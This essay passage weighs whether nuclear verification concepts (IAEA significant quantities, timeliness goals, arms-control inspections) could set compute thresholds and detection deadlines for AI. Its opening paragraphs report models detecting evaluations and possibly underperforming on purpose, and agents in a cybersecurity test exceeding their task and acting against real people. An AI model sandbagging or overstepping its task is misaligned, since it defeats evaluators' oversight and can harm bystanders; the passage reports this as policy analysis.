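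The equivalent worry for ability is that a model will deliberately do badly. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) cites research in which models detected evaluations with up to 80% accuracy, and says that models adjust their outputs when they detect one. A high score therefore shows that a model can do the task, but a low score could mean that it can't, that it deliberately did badly, or that the evaluators asked in the wrong way.

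Testing an AI system can also cause harm. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) had gone beyond their task during a cybersecurity test and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute was ready to resume most of its work around the start of October, after it had tightened the agents' internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed how it designs them. Opening a can of plutonium is also risky, but the risks are well understood and mostly confined to the room.

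### The case against the nuclear analogy

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reproduces a paper that Panda wrote for a February 2026 meeting of more than 60 specialists. Panda writes that the IAEA can use physics to define significant quantities "mostly a priori", but that finding the equivalent amount of compute is "a much less tractable problem" because data, training methods and system design matter so much. Private companies also make and own most of the chips, while states have always monopolised the nuclear material in weapons programmes. Participants at the meeting doubted that anyone could create a full AI counterpart to the non-proliferation regime, and preferred to begin with narrower agreements.

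Panda is right about compute but gives the IAEA too much credit. The agency's list of materials came from physics, but it wrote in 1983 that no physical axiom could supply its numbers, and the 8 kg figure began as a committee's rounded estimate for one kind of bomb.

An IAEA inspector can count centrifuges, measure isotopes and find traces of fissile material, but Rost objects that AI capabilities "have no equivalent". Evaluations can show that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one. Someone judging a model's most advanced work might also have to be as capable as the model, a problem nuclear inspectors don't face. Rost concludes that unless these problems are solved, an "IAEA for AI" would copy the agency's form but lack the measurements that make it trustworthy.

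The contrast is slightly too sharp, because the IAEA can show that no declared plutonium is missing but can't prove that there is no secret plant. It can only look for signs of one and report that it found none. Evaluators are in much the same position with every model, including those that developers willingly hand over. Judging a model's work also doesn't always require equal ability. If a model breaks into a test network, evaluators can see that it succeeded even if they couldn't have done it themselves. Rost's argument is strongest for work that is hard to check, such as a plan for an experiment that nobody has run.

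Other critics object to the whole comparison. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls it "conceptually flawed", mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology. Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that verifying a comprehensive ban on AI would be technically almost impossible because advanced work is secret and the number of users is huge. That seems right for a ban on AI in general, but it is too pessimistic about very large training runs, which need buildings that satellites can see.

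Panda and James McKeon are more sympathetic in *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026). They think AI researchers often mix up two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian programme is civilian, while arms control treaties let rival states check that each is keeping to negotiated limits. A rule about AI companies' training runs resembles IAEA verification, and an agreement between Washington and Beijing resembles an arms control treaty. The distinction matters for choosing a number because two rivals can agree to limit anything they can both observe, as missile treaties did with launchers, whether or not it is the one indispensable ingredient. But rivals can also abandon a limit that no longer suits them. Panda and McKeon expect politics to remain a bigger obstacle than technology, and Iran's uranium is good evidence for that.

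LaRoche and Panda carry the argument further in their podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), urging governments to regulate AI at home before attempting international frameworks. Hatz thinks critics ask too much of the analogy. Her review found that many works use nuclear history to describe a problem precisely or to show what won't work, and neither use requires the technologies to be alike. On this view, finding that no AI quantity behaves like plutonium would itself be a useful result of the comparison.

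### How far an agreed number would go

Supporters of compute limits can reasonably answer most of this by pointing out that the IAEA's quantities are conventions. So is the 20% enrichment line, which regulators drew for uranium they expected to exist only in small amounts. Inspectors have worked with rounded figures for almost fifty years, so agreeing on a number for AI may matter more than finding a natural threshold.

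*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives a further supporting example from arms control. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not results from seismology. Such judgments have limits, since the two sides never agreed on inspections and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

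A convention can set a threshold, but it can't ensure that the threshold applies to the right quantity. If the Natural Resources Defense Council is correct that 8 kg of plutonium is eight times too much, the IAEA is still monitoring the right material and could fix the mistake by changing one figure. Physics also limits how wrong the figure can be, because no improvement in design will make a bomb from a few grams. Nobody knows of a similar minimum for compute. Changing a compute threshold might not help much if a dangerous model comes from distillation, or from a modest model that spends a long time reasoning.

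There is no agreement on whether compute thresholds should rise or fall over time. The study for the European Commission's research centre recommended raising the EU threshold, whereas treaty proposals would lower their limits as algorithms improve. Both make sense for their purposes. The EU threshold is meant to pick out the most advanced models of the day, which keep getting bigger. Treaty limits are meant to keep a particular level of ability out of reach, and better algorithms let developers reach that level with less compute. The IAEA has never had to choose between the two, because the danger of 8 kg of plutonium does not depend on how many countries have it.

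An AI number would also need frequent revision. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, a fixed limit on compute would be ten times too lenient in a little over two years. The IAEA's example is discouraging, since it has failed to revise its own quantities, partly because of the cost.

The reply works much better for reporting requirements than for bans. If a reporting threshold is too low, some companies fill in unnecessary forms. If it is too high, the government loses some information and can lower the threshold the next year. Gomes proposes a reporting rule under which every training run above a set size would leave a signed record of the chips and computation used, with no restriction on what anyone trains. Daley considers an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare large runs and let monitors check them, so that neither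 could surprise the other. A roughly correct threshold is good enough for these purposes. A ban needs a much more accurate one, because it stops useful work above the threshold and implies that work below it is acceptable.

### What an AI timeliness goal would measure

For each monitoring scheme, Daley asks whether detection would come soon enough to be useful. The IAEA bases its answer on conversion times. An AI inspectorate would first have to decide what counts as diversion, and its deadline for detection would vary widely depending on that definition.

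| What goes wrong | What the clock would measure | Rough time available |
|---|---|---|
| Chips disappear | From the loss to the end of a banned training run | About a month for 1,000 H100s to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Declared chips do an undeclared run | From the start of the run to its end | About a month for 10,000 H100s to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, or 3 days for 100,000 |
| Someone copies the weights | From the copying to the first harmful use | Minutes to hours |
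| A model gains a dangerous ability | From the ability's appearance to a test that finds it | Depends on how often evaluators test |

Missing chips are the closest match to missing plutonium. The times for training runs are based on 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, and would be less than half as long with the draft treaty's 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation. They also depend on the culprit having a building, power, data and working code ready, much as the IAEA assumes that a state has its conversion plant ready. Detection can be slow. The smuggling network that moved $160 million worth of chips operated for about eight months, while a well-prepared buyer with all of those chips could have finished a 10²⁴ FLOP run in less than a week.

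Inspectors have a better chance of catching an undeclared run on declared chips, because they know where to look and can stop the run before it produces a finished model. With a limit of 10²⁵ operations, monthly checks would be barely frequent enough for a cluster of 10,000 H100s. They would be too infrequent for a cluster ten times larger, where inspectors would need instruments that report continuously. Daley's warning applies here, because more detailed records would give more assurance but also reveal more about a developer's methods. The leading country has the most to lose from such disclosure and may not want its rival to have early warning at all.

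No inspection schedule can meet a deadline of minutes, so a timeliness goal would be pointless for stolen weights. Governments would have to rely on preventing the theft, which is also how they protect HEU against terrorists.

For capability, the deadline would depend on how quickly models improve between tests. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the longest time horizon grows by about 21% in one month and 78% in three months, and increases tenfold in a year. The IAEA uses these three periods for unirradiated direct-use material, used fuel and LEU, respectively. Annual testing would be far too slow, and monthly testing might be adequate if evaluators had access to models that companies had not yet released. It would also matter how quickly governments could act on a warning. If they needed six months to agree on a response, the longest time horizon would have tripled by the time they acted.

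Even a timely test might not settle whether a dangerous ability had arrived. Panda points out that when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, American aircraft collected radioactive particles from the air, yet analysts still argued about whether they came from a weapon or an accident. President Truman appears to have remained doubtful well after 1949. A new AI ability leaves no such physical evidence and may appear gradually over several models, so an inspectorate would have to agree beforehand on which test result to start timing from.
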